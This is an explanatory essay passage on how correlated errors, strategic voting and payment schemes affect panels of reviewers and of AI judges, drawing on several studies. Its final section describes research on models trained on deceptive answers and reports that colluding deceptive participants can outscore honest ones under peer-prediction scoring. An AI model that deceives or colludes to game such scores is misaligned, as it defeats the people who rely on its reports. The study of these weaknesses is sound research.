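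| Reviewers | Error if independent | Error with latent correlation 0.59 | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.9% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 15.0% | 2.3 |
| 101 | below 0.1% | 13.8% | 2.7 |
| Limit | 0% | 13.7% | 2.8 |

Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few reviewers. Shared errors do more damage when the whole list must be right. If each of the 20 files has its own shared influence, independent of the others, even an unlimited panel gets the entire list right only about 5% of the time, compared with 67% for nine independent reviewers.

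Weaker correlation does much less damage. At a latent correlation of 0.3 the error levels off at 6.2%, and at 0.1 it levels off at 0.4%. Li and Hai prove that if the latent correlation is positive under both possible truths, every rule that uses only the votes has some error that more voters can't eliminate.

The correlation between votes can also differ between defective and clean files, and near-unanimity may then be evidence that the majority is wrong. Suppose that, on average, 80% of reviewers mark a defective file and 20% mark a clean one. Suppose also that the latent correlation is 0.2 for defective files and 0.8 for clean ones. In a very large panel, 84% support favours a defect by about 11 to 1, but 99.9% support favours a clean file by about 117 to 1. Almost complete agreement is much more likely when a shared error has misled the reviewers, and the high correlation on clean files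 makes such errors possible.

### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

The effective number of votes depends on r, the correlation between two reviewers' errors, while the error formula uses the latent correlation ρ. In the example above, ρ is 0.59. Two reviewers are both wrong about 9.8% of files, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, and dividing the difference by p(1−p), or 0.16, gives an r of 0.36. Swapping the two correlations would give a ceiling of 1.7 effective votes instead of 2.8, and a minimum error of 8% instead of 14%.

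The majority's error also depends on more than r and the voters' competence. Suppose each reviewer is right 51% of the time on 41% of the files and always right on the rest. Competence averages 0.8, r is 0.36, and the majority's error still tends to zero as reviewers are added, though very slowly. Now suppose each reviewer is right 49% of the time on 38% of the files and 98.7% of the time on the rest. Competence and r are unchanged, but the majority's error tends to 38%. The 13.7% in the table therefore depends on the shared influence being normally distributed, because the distribution determines how many files each reviewer is more likely to get wrong than right.

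Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, makes the same point for small juries, where many different voting patterns can have the same competence and pairwise correlations. If the votes have no dependence beyond a pairwise correlation of r, a majority of three reviewers with competence 0.8 is right with probability 0.896 − 0.288r, which is lower than a single reviewer's accuracy when r is above one third. But Kaniovski also finds a family of distributions in which the correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy.

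### When correlation helps

If voters tend to make their mistakes on different questions, their errors are negatively correlated, and a majority can do better than it would with independent errors. Suppose three reviewers check ten defective files and each misses two. If no two reviewers miss the same file, at least two of them catch each one, so the majority catches all ten.

| Which files they miss | Correlation r | Files the majority misses |
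|---|---|---|
| Six different files | −0.25 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.04 on average |
| Each pair of reviewers misses one file together | 0.375 | 3 |
| All three miss the same two | 1 | 2 |

When the reviewers miss six different files, two of them always catch what the third misses. These three votes are equivalent to six independent ones under the formula.

The majority makes more mistakes in the third row than in the last, even though the correlation is lower. Two wrong votes on a file are enough to make the majority wrong, and a third doesn't change the result, so the majority makes the most mistakes when the wrong votes fall two to a file.

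Ladha saw the value of offsetting errors as an argument for free speech, since people who hear opposing views are less likely to share the same mistakes. Pivato adds the example of adversarial trials, in which each side presents its own case, and notes that rival parties can have a similar effect, though errors shared within a party may outweigh the benefit. A large panel can't have strongly negative correlations between most of its members, because the variance of the vote share can't be negative. The average correlation among n equally competent voters must therefore be at least −1/(n−1), which is −0.5 for three voters and −0.01 for 101.

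### One blind spot in a list of 20 files

Suppose that, because of the comment in file 11, each of the nine reviewers has only a 0.3 chance of marking that file. They still have competence 0.8 on the other 19 files, and their errors are independent given the comment.

| | 9 reviewers | 21 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| File 11 found | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Item accuracy | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| Exact recovery | 6.8% | 2.6% |

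Adding reviewers raises accuracy on individual items but makes a perfect list less likely. As the panel grows, its output settles on a list that is correct except for omitting file 11. If file 11 will crash the program, adding reviewers has made the crash more likely.

AI systems can have blind spots of this kind too. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe AI agents that agree on a wrong answer and outvote a minority that has the right one.

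Changing what some reviewers see works better than adding more who see the same thing. If five of the nine reviewers receive the files with the comments removed, their competence on file 11 is also 0.8, and the majority finds the defect 71% of the time instead of 9.9%. In a large panel split in the same proportions, about 58% of reviewers would mark the file, so adding reviewers would again make the majority more reliable.

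## How panels of AI judges perform

Asking several language models to judge the same answer and taking the majority vote costs little. How much this helps depends largely on how often the models are wrong about the same answers, which several studies have measured.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to judge the same 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty", and neither implies nor contradicts "The man is famous". Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

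Each of the nine judges was right between 64% and 72% of the time. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Five of the judges were equivalent to almost two, and at this correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been right on about 29 pairs and would almost certainly never all have been wrong. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% when Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

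The simulation groups the sentence pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed, to allow for some pairs being hard for everyone. This explains only 7% of the gap with three groups and 14% with ten. But the annotators' disagreement shows what people find hard, and a pair that is easy for people could still mislead every model.

The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs that split the panel. A careful person who rechecked every split pair would catch about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but would have to recheck two-thirds of all the pairs.

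### The panel and its best member

Kohli repeated the experiment on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a task where judges choose the more likely of two explanations (AlphaNLI), and on one where they choose the better of two AI answers (RewardBench). The panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes each time.

Two other studies compare a panel with its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 small models the reference answer and had them mark other models' solutions as correct or incorrect. The study then formed all ten possible three-member juries from the five most accurate judges.

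| Task | Panel | Majority right | Best single judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier explanation, AlphaNLI | 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two answers, RewardBench | 9 models | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Marking solutions | Best jury of 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

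The panel never beats its best member by more than 0.2 percentage points, and in four of the six rows it is clearly worse. The jury in the last row is the most direct test of voting because its members were almost equally good. Their average accuracy was 89.3%, and three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 96.8% by majority vote. The actual jury beat its best judge by only 0.06 points, which is less than the sampling error.

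Adding weaker judges can also dilute the votes of better ones. When Kohli removed one judge at a time from the panel of nine, its accuracy on the first set of sentence pairs rose in six of the nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges.

These comparisons put panels at a disadvantage, because nobody knows which judge is best until the answers are known. Panels do well compared with a judge picked at random. On the first set of sentence pairs, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points below the panel. In the Colombian study, the average model scored 74.6%, almost ten points below the majority vote, which beat 11 of the 15 models. Kohli also cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges on six datasets.

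The best judge on one task may not be the best on another, even if the tasks look alike. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on the first set of sentence pairs it came third with 68.3%, well below the panel. In the SLMJury tests, Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best at judging whether solutions were right or wrong, but it came ninth at scoring conversations on a five-point scale, where the judges' scores were compared with those of two much larger models.

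Finding the best judge also takes a fair number of questions with known answers. If one judge is right 71.8% of the time and another 67.5%, and their errors have the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, it takes about 550 such questions for the expected difference between their scores to reach two standard errors. Someone with that many should probably use the best judge, while someone with none is safer with the panel.

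### Why different models give the same wrong answer

When two AI models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, even if there are several to choose from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one collection of benchmarks and 71 on another. On some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more, which gives less reason to expect that shared errors will fade as models improve.

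An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in a general-knowledge benchmark, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options for each question, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, so some of these questions had one very tempting wrong answer, while on others the models were just guessing.

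On Colombian law questions, the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may overstate how much their errors overlap. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, it is automatically 100% on any question that only one model missed.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge but voting fails to extract it. The figure is weak evidence for that, because with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include at least one correct answer on 98.7% of the questions.

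Choosing models from different developers seems to help only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and Hai tested 28 models and, after adjusting for capability, found no clear effect of model family on how often models made the same errors on bad items. Knowing a model's developer may also not be enough to tell how the model was built. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

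Rewording the question, reversing the order of the answers or making the models' output more random did not make Kohli's judges more independent either. In each case, the panel was still equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered this to 1.9, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Another way to seek varied opinions is to assign each judge a different character, such as a strict or lenient examiner. Laddha and colleagues tried six such instructions. When a strong judge, Qwen3-14B, gave quick verdicts, its accuracy varied by at most 0.08 points across the instructions, which suggests that its verdicts hardly changed. The instruction to be lenient did change the verdicts of a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered its accuracy from 87% to 77%.

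### Asking the same model again

Resampling one model is the easiest way to get more votes. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes on four tasks in which a judge approves or rejects something: checking a claim against evidence, checking a mathematical solution, reviewing a program, and telling a true answer from a common misconception. Each model judged every item four times, once with the randomness turned off and three times with it on.

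Repeated votes from the same model were nearly identical. In the one-factor model from the previous section, their latent correlation had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, compared with about 0.59 for votes from models in different families. Taking the majority of three votes from the same model barely reduced the average loss.

Resampling works better when models have to solve a problem themselves. Yang and colleagues tested small models, with three to eight billion parameters, on four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. Taking the most common of several answers from the same model raised average accuracy from 48.6% to 53.2%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74.2% to 80.8%.

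This is probably because a long solution can go wrong in many ways, so the wrong answers are spread over many numbers. The correct answer can then win with well under half of the votes, as in the many-option version of the jury theorem. But when a judge can only approve or reject, all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

### What a better rule can recover

Even if the judges' errors overlap, a different aggregation rule might make better use of their votes, so Kohli first tried reweighting them. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates reliability from the votes alone, did worse than a plain majority on the first set of sentence pairs. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about 11% of the gap between the actual panel and independent judges. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy never gained more than 0.2 points. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights,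 closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority on AlphaNLI.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent opinion out of 2.2 effective votes, and expects methods like CARE, which model the hidden influences on judges, to meet the same limit. But the experiments did not include CARE, and the effective number of votes is not enough to prove such a limit because it describes only how much the vote share varies. The results show that the usual methods recover very little.

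Changing the number of approvals a panel requires helped more in Li and Hai's study. They assumed that wrongly accepting a bad item could be between a quarter and four times as serious as wrongly rejecting a good one, after allowing for how common bad items are. They used half of the items to estimate each judge's error rates and the correlations between judges, chose the number of approvals with the lowest predicted loss, and measured the actual loss on the other half.

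| Rule for the threshold | Average loss | Reduction from majority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60.25 | none |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 | 12.9% |
| Best threshold given the measured correlations | 50.77 | 15.7% |

Most of the gain came from using each judge's error rates and how serious each of the two kinds of mistake is, which would also help a panel of independent judges. Modelling the correlations between judges changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but accounted for less than a fifth of the improvement, so the thresholds chosen with and without it must often have performed about equally well. Both methods need items with known answers, and Li and Hai tested them on new items from the same four benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on other kinds of items.

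All of these rules use only the votes. Under Li and Hai's model of correlated errors, any such rule will still make some errors however many judges are added, so it makes sense to look at the judges' reasoning as well. Yang and colleagues built a system that merges the steps shared by several AI agents' solutions, finds the points where the solutions diverge, and uses another model to judge which branch has better support. Across four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks, the system was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer, the system chose the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics and 82% of the time on competition problems.

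The details of the method seem to matter. A model asked to act as a judge, without being focused on the points of disagreement, did slightly worse than majority voting under three of the four ways of organising the agents. Yang and colleagues also trained their comparing model on examples with known answers, including some where the popular answer was wrong, so part of the gain comes from information that a majority vote doesn't have.

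Letting judges debate can make them less accurate. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give verdicts, read one another's reasoning and revise, for up to five rounds. In every arrangement they tried, the debate was less accurate than its strongest member working alone. The most accurate debate scored 0.8 points lower than its strongest member, and the most accurate debate between different kinds of model scored 3.3 points lower. They suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge who was right.

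### Mistakes or defensible readings

Some of the answers counted as errors in these studies may be reasonable. In Kohli's first set of sentence pairs, at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. On the other 821, more than 20% of the annotators disagreed with the answer Kohli treated as correct.

On the pairs that all nine judges got wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although this was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all the pairs. The models may misjudge when two sentences conflict. Or they may use the word more broadly than the annotators do, for instance by calling two descriptions contradictory because they probably refer to different scenes. If all nine models used the same broad definition, the resulting disagreements with the annotators would look like shared mistakes.

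Ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap. On the 179 clearest pairs, the panel of nine judges was still worth 2.7 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from a crowd's vote, it was worth 2.0. The finding that nine judges are worth two or three independent votes therefore seems fairly reliable. The 22-point shortfall on the first dataset is less so, since the shortfall on RewardBench was 6.8 points.

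The same problem affects Kohli's comparison with people. Ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But the correct answer was defined as the majority view of the 100 annotators, so an error most of them shared would not count as an error.

Benchmarks with official answers have flaws too. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten legal questions that were hardest for the models. Two depended on a document the models had not received, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". If an official answer is wrong, good judges will agree on a different one and all be marked wrong. This could be one reason more accurate models appear to share more of their errors.

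### When the judges are close to guessing

A panel also needs competent members, and models that do well on other tasks can be poor judges of a particular kind of question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Experienced researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

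The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Even Fable 5's score could be luck, given how many models were tested. A judge that is right 55% of the time would need about 400 pairs to score, on average, two standard errors above chance.

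The standard of correctness is also unreliable. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. If one proposal in each pair really is better and the researchers err independently, the agreement formula used earlier for the three file reviewers implies that each was right only about 62% of the time. Discussion and filtering raised agreement considerably, but they also removed the pairs that were hardest to judge. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the researchers spent too little time on each proposal, about ten minutes by the commenter's estimate, and that the model wrote too little and could not search the web.

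Even if a model really is right 60% of the time, whether a panel of such models would help depends on how their errors are spread across the pairs, as with the misleading files in the previous section. The table compares judges who are right 60% of the time on every pair with judges who are right 80% of the time on half of the pairs and 40% on the other half. On any given pair, the judges err independently.

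| Judges | 60% on every pair | 80% on half, 40% on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 62.3% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 51.0% |

In the second case, a large panel is hardly more accurate than a coin toss. Its members still agree with one another more often than they would by chance, so someone might mistake their agreement for accuracy.

The models' competence on TASTE seems to be uneven in this way. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. If all the models do this, a larger panel will make the same mistake more consistently.

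Models that do poorly on TASTE can still be good at other kinds of research work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments and learn from the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Small judges also vary from one task to another. When Qwen2.5-7B gave quick verdicts in the SLMJury tests, it was right about 96% of the time on mathematics and 59% on general reasoning. A panel's accuracy on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

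### From single answers to whole lists

These accuracy figures are all for questions with one correct answer. To see what they imply for exact recovery, suppose a panel judges each item on a list with the accuracy it had in one of these studies, and its errors are independent across items.

| Accuracy on each item | All of 5 items right | All of 20 items right |
|---|---|---|
| 84.3% (majority, Colombian law) | 43% | 3% |
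| 89.6% (best small jury) | 58% | 11% |
| 92.7% (majority, RewardBench) | 68% | 22% |
| 95.5% (best judge, RewardBench) | 79% | 40% |
| 99.5% (independent judges, RewardBench) | 98% | 90% |

On RewardBench, the best judge is only 2.8 points more accurate than the panel on single items, but nearly twice as likely to get a list of 20 entirely right. Shared errors also look much more damaging when measured on whole lists. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would get nine lists out of ten entirely right, instead of about one in five.

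These are rough figures, because a panel's errors on one list probably aren't independent. If all 20 files come from the same programmer, a habit that confuses the judges in one file may confuse them in others. When errors cluster in fewer lists, more lists are perfect. With 92.7% accuracy on each item, the share of perfect lists of 20 could in principle be anything from zero to 92.7%.

Sending only the disputed items to a person would help less when a whole list must be correct than it does for single questions. In Kohli's first experiment, all the judges gave the same wrong answer for 29 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. At that rate, about 45% of lists of 20 would contain at least one unanimous mistake, even if a person corrected every item on which the panel disagreed. That share would fall below 10% only if unanimous mistakes fell to about five in 1,000.

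## Voters who have reasons to misreport

So far, every reviewer has marked exactly the files they think are defective. A reviewer might do otherwise to save effort or protect a colleague. Even a reviewer who wants only an accurate list can have good reason to vote against their own evidence.

### Voting as if the vote were decisive

Suppose half of the files are defective, and nine lenient reviewers each mark 90% of defective files and 40% of clean ones. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) uses these rates in an example about pandemic policy. The panel lists a file if at least five reviewers mark it. The ninth reviewer thinks file 11 is defective and knows the other eight vote honestly.

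The ninth vote changes the result only if the others split four to four. With reviewers this lenient, four marks out of eight is strong evidence that a file is clean. Each mark multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while each missing mark divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Even if the ninth reviewer has evidence of a defect, a four-four split leaves odds of about 22 to 1 that the file is clean, so the ninth reviewer should leave it unmarked.

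*Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that honest voting, which Condorcet's theorem assumes, need not be a Nash equilibrium even if all voters share the same goal. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own vote. The original nine reviewers, who are right 80% of the time on defective and clean files alike, have no reason to misreport when half of the files are defective, because a four-to-four split among the other eight is no evidence either way. They do have a reason to misreport when only one file in ten is defective.

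Misreporting of this kind can help the group. If one of the lenient reviewers always votes "clean", the panel's accuracy rises from 86.6% to 91.1%. A second such reviewer raises it to 93.9%, but a third lowers it to 92.2%. With two reviewers who always vote "clean" and seven honest ones, no reviewer can improve the result by changing only how they vote, so this is an equilibrium.

*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) shows more generally that when voters share a goal, some equilibrium is at least as accurate as honest voting. The combination of voting strategies that is right most often is an equilibrium, because if one voter could gain by changing strategy, all would gain, and a more accurate combination would exist. So if honest voting finds the truth in large groups, some equilibrium does too.

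The panel could also correct its threshold. The formula for approval votes gives a threshold of seven marks for these reviewers, which makes the panel right 96.1% of the time. Honest voting is then an equilibrium, because a reviewer's vote matters only when exactly six of the others have marked the file, and then the reviewer's own evidence should decide. But if two reviewers still correct for the old threshold by always voting "clean", the panel finds fewer than half of the defective files.

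There are also bad equilibria, such as everybody always voting "clean", where no single reviewer can change the result. Han and colleagues exclude such cases by considering groups of voters who can change their votes together. They also allow some voters to want the same outcome whatever the truth is, provided that neither side has enough of these voters to decide the vote. They prove that when no group can gain more than a negligible amount by coordinating, a large electorate almost certainly makes the decision that most voters would want if they knew the truth.

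Honest voting has no such guarantee. In another of their examples, a voter sees a warning sign with probability 0.8 if a virus is dangerous and 0.6 if it isn't, so the majority of a large, honest electorate votes for restrictions in both cases. If voters who see the sign vote for restrictions only 70% of the time, support is 56% when the virus is dangerous and 42% when it isn't, and the majority is right in both cases. Voters need to know how common the sign is in each case to choose this strategy.

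Voters with no evidence can make it easier for the others to vote honestly. *Sincere voting in large elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) shows that, in large electorates, adding voters who receive no information either way reverses Austen-Smith and Banks's finding. Such voters could do the balancing that the two reviewers did above.

### Unanimous juries

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that strategic voting can undermine the protection that a unanimity rule seems to give innocent defendants. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each of 12 jurors has private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. The jurors consider convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad.

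If all 12 voted honestly, they would convict an innocent defendant about four times in a billion, and a guilty one 7% of the time. But under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if the other 11 vote to convict. Eleven honest votes to convict would be overwhelming evidence of guilt, so a juror whose evidence suggests innocence should vote to convict anyway. But if every juror does this, the votes contain no information. In the equilibrium between these extremes, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 81% of the time. Eleven votes to convict are then just enough evidence of guilt to offset one juror's evidence of innocence.

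A jury of 12 that votes this way convicts 13.9% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones. The share of innocent defendants convicted is 7.9% with three jurors and rises towards 15.7% as the jury grows. If jurors want to be 90% sure of guilt before convicting, they convict 0.7% of the innocent but acquit 65% of the guilty. If seven votes out of 12 were enough to convict and jurors considered the two errors equally bad, honest voting would be an equilibrium, with 0.4% of the innocent convicted and 1.9% of the guilty acquitted.

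According to Han and colleagues, Feddersen and Pesendorfer also show that every rule short of unanimity has an equilibrium in which large groups reach the correct verdict. The problem is therefore specific to unanimity, and it also depends on jurors not talking to one another. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* argues for the rule by considering communication and mistrials. Jurors who share a goal can tell one another what their evidence suggests and then all vote for the verdict that the combined evidence supports.

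People seem to reason this way to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* gave groups of three or six people a similar decision in a laboratory. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence suggested innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well.

### Voters who abstain

Voting takes time, and in a large group one vote rarely decides the result. In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, Meir and Ghalme (2025) ask whether the better option, meaning the one more people support, still wins if people vote only when their chance of changing the outcome seems worth the time. In their model, everyone who votes does so honestly.

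In one example, 40% of people support option B and always vote. The other 60% support the better option, A, but only a sixth of them always vote. For the rest, the burden of voting varies from person to person, spread evenly between zero and the full value of winning. If the population is large and people estimate their influence correctly, almost none of this last group votes, and B wins by about four votes to one.

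Real turnout is much higher than this theory predicts, and Meir and Ghalme cite a field experiment in which people greatly overestimated the chance of a close result. If people always feel somewhat influential when they expect a near-tie, there is a second stable equilibrium, in which enough of A's supporters turn out to make the race almost even and about 80% of the population votes.

The outcome depends on how people judge their influence. Meir and Ghalme consider estimates proportional to m^(−α) × n^(−β), up to some maximum, where n is the expected number of voters and m is the expected margin as a share of the votes. A's probability of winning tends to 1 if α is greater than 2β, and to one half if α is smaller. When α is exactly 2β, the probability can tend to a value in between, and in the example with α = 1 it tends to 95%. (The paper reverses the inequality, but the direction given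 here follows from its lemma and simulation.) So a large population can still have a real chance of choosing the worse option, even when most people vote.

When votes are evidence, abstaining can help. In an earlier example, two weaker colleagues lowered a good reviewer's accuracy. They would do better to abstain if they know they are weaker.

### Payment when some answers are known

Many people who label data for AI systems are paid by the task and have no interest in the result. They may answer carelessly, or tick every option to be safe. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) consider questions with one correct answer and look for a payment rule that makes workers tick exactly the options they think possible. The employer mixes in a few questions with known answers and bases the payment on how workers answer those.

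Shah and colleagues first prove that no payment can get workers to tick exactly the options they think could be correct, whatever their beliefs. Ticking an option would have to pay strictly more on average than leaving it unticked whenever its probability is above zero, and strictly less when its probability is zero. Expected payment changes continuously with probability, so it can't switch from less to more as soon as the probability rises above zero. They therefore assume that beliefs are coarse, meaning that a worker gives each option a probability of either zero or more than some fixed amount ρ.

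Under this assumption, the following payment works. The worker starts with a full bonus and loses a share ρ of what remains for each wrong option ticked. A worker who fails to tick the correct option on even one of the known questions loses the whole bonus.

Suppose ρ is 0.1, there is one known question, and a worker gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.

| Options ticked | Chance of including the answer | Bonus if included | Expected bonus |
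|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| First two | 85% | 90% | 76.5% |
| First three | 100% | 81% | 81% |
| All four | 100% | 72.9% | 72.9% |

The honest ballot pays most. To see why this holds generally, suppose the ticked options have total probability s, and the worker considers adding one with probability b. The chance of being paid rises from s to s + b, but the payment shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ. Adding the option is worthwhile if

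(s + b) × (1 − ρ) > s,

which is the same as b > ρ(s + b). Since s + b is at most 1, any option with a probability above ρ passes, and an option with probability zero fails. If beliefs are not coarse, workers leave out options that seem unlikely compared with the ones they have ticked.

Shah and colleagues prove that, of all the payment rules that make honesty optimal, theirs pays the least to someone who ticks every option. With five questions whose answers are known, six options each and ρ = 0.1, that person gets 7% of the bonus. An honest worker can lose the whole bonus through one mistake, which might put off people who dislike risk.

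The method doesn't carry over directly to hidden sets, where several options can be correct. For the file reviewers, a simple alternative is to pay a fixed amount for each correct judgement on files whose status is known. A reviewer then earns the most on average by marking the files they think are more likely than not to be defective.

### Peer prediction

If no answers are known, the payment has to depend on what other reviewers report. Paying reviewers for agreeing with a colleague can penalize honest reports. If one file in ten is defective, a reviewer of competence 0.8 who sees a defect expects only a 38% chance that a colleague will also mark the file defective, so reporting "clean" is more likely to produce agreement.

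Peer prediction instead pays for reports that help to predict a colleague's report. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use, the payment is

log P(colleague's report | your report) − log P(colleague's report).

In the earlier case, one file in five is defective and both reviewers have competence 0.8. The probability that your colleague marks a file is 32% overall, 50% if you mark it and 23.5% if you don't. If you both mark the file, you receive log(0.50/0.32), or 0.45. The other payments are calculated in the same way.

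| Your report | Colleague marks | Colleague doesn't | Average if you saw a defect | Average if you saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 0.45 | −0.31 | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| Clean | −0.31 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.02 |

A voter earns more by reporting honestly in both situations. Agreement on "defective" earns more than agreement on "clean" because it is rarer, so always giving the common answer has no advantage. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the average payment is highest when the probability in it is the true one, which happens when the voter reports honestly.

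All this assumes the colleague is honest. If everybody says "clean" about every file, saying "clean" is also your best reply, so this useless agreement is an equilibrium. With the fixed payments in the table, these reviewers even earn more than honest ones, 0.12 per file compared with an average of 0.03.

The remedy is to base the probabilities on how people actually report. If everyone always says "clean", a colleague's report is certain with or without yours, and the payment is zero. Qiu and colleagues give a theorem, which they credit to earlier work by Schoenebeck and Yu, that honesty is then an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. (If everybody reports the opposite of what they think, they earn just as much.)

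The theorem requires each report to depend only on the reviewer's own answer to the question. Reviewers who can all see some other feature of the files can earn much more by basing their reports on that feature. If they mark every file whose name starts with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and half of the names do, each of them earns log 2, or 0.69, per file. That is about 20 times the honest payment, even though the reports contain no information about defects. Peer prediction therefore relies on the truth being the easiest thing for people to coordinate on.

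### What an incentive means for a language model

A score can act as an incentive for a language model even though the model isn't paid, and whether or not it wants anything. Qiu and colleagues use the peer-prediction score as a training signal. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the models are at an equilibrium when further training would not change how any of them answers. A score can also influence a model that is not being trained, if the model reasons about how to get a high score.

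In the method, participants answer questions, and a separate and possibly much weaker model acts as an expert. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the difference between the two log probabilities.

For the main test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied correct answers. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well.

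However, the scores came from four copies of one model, only one of which was told to deceive. In a separate test with a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the group was deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The theorem doesn't cover participants who collude.

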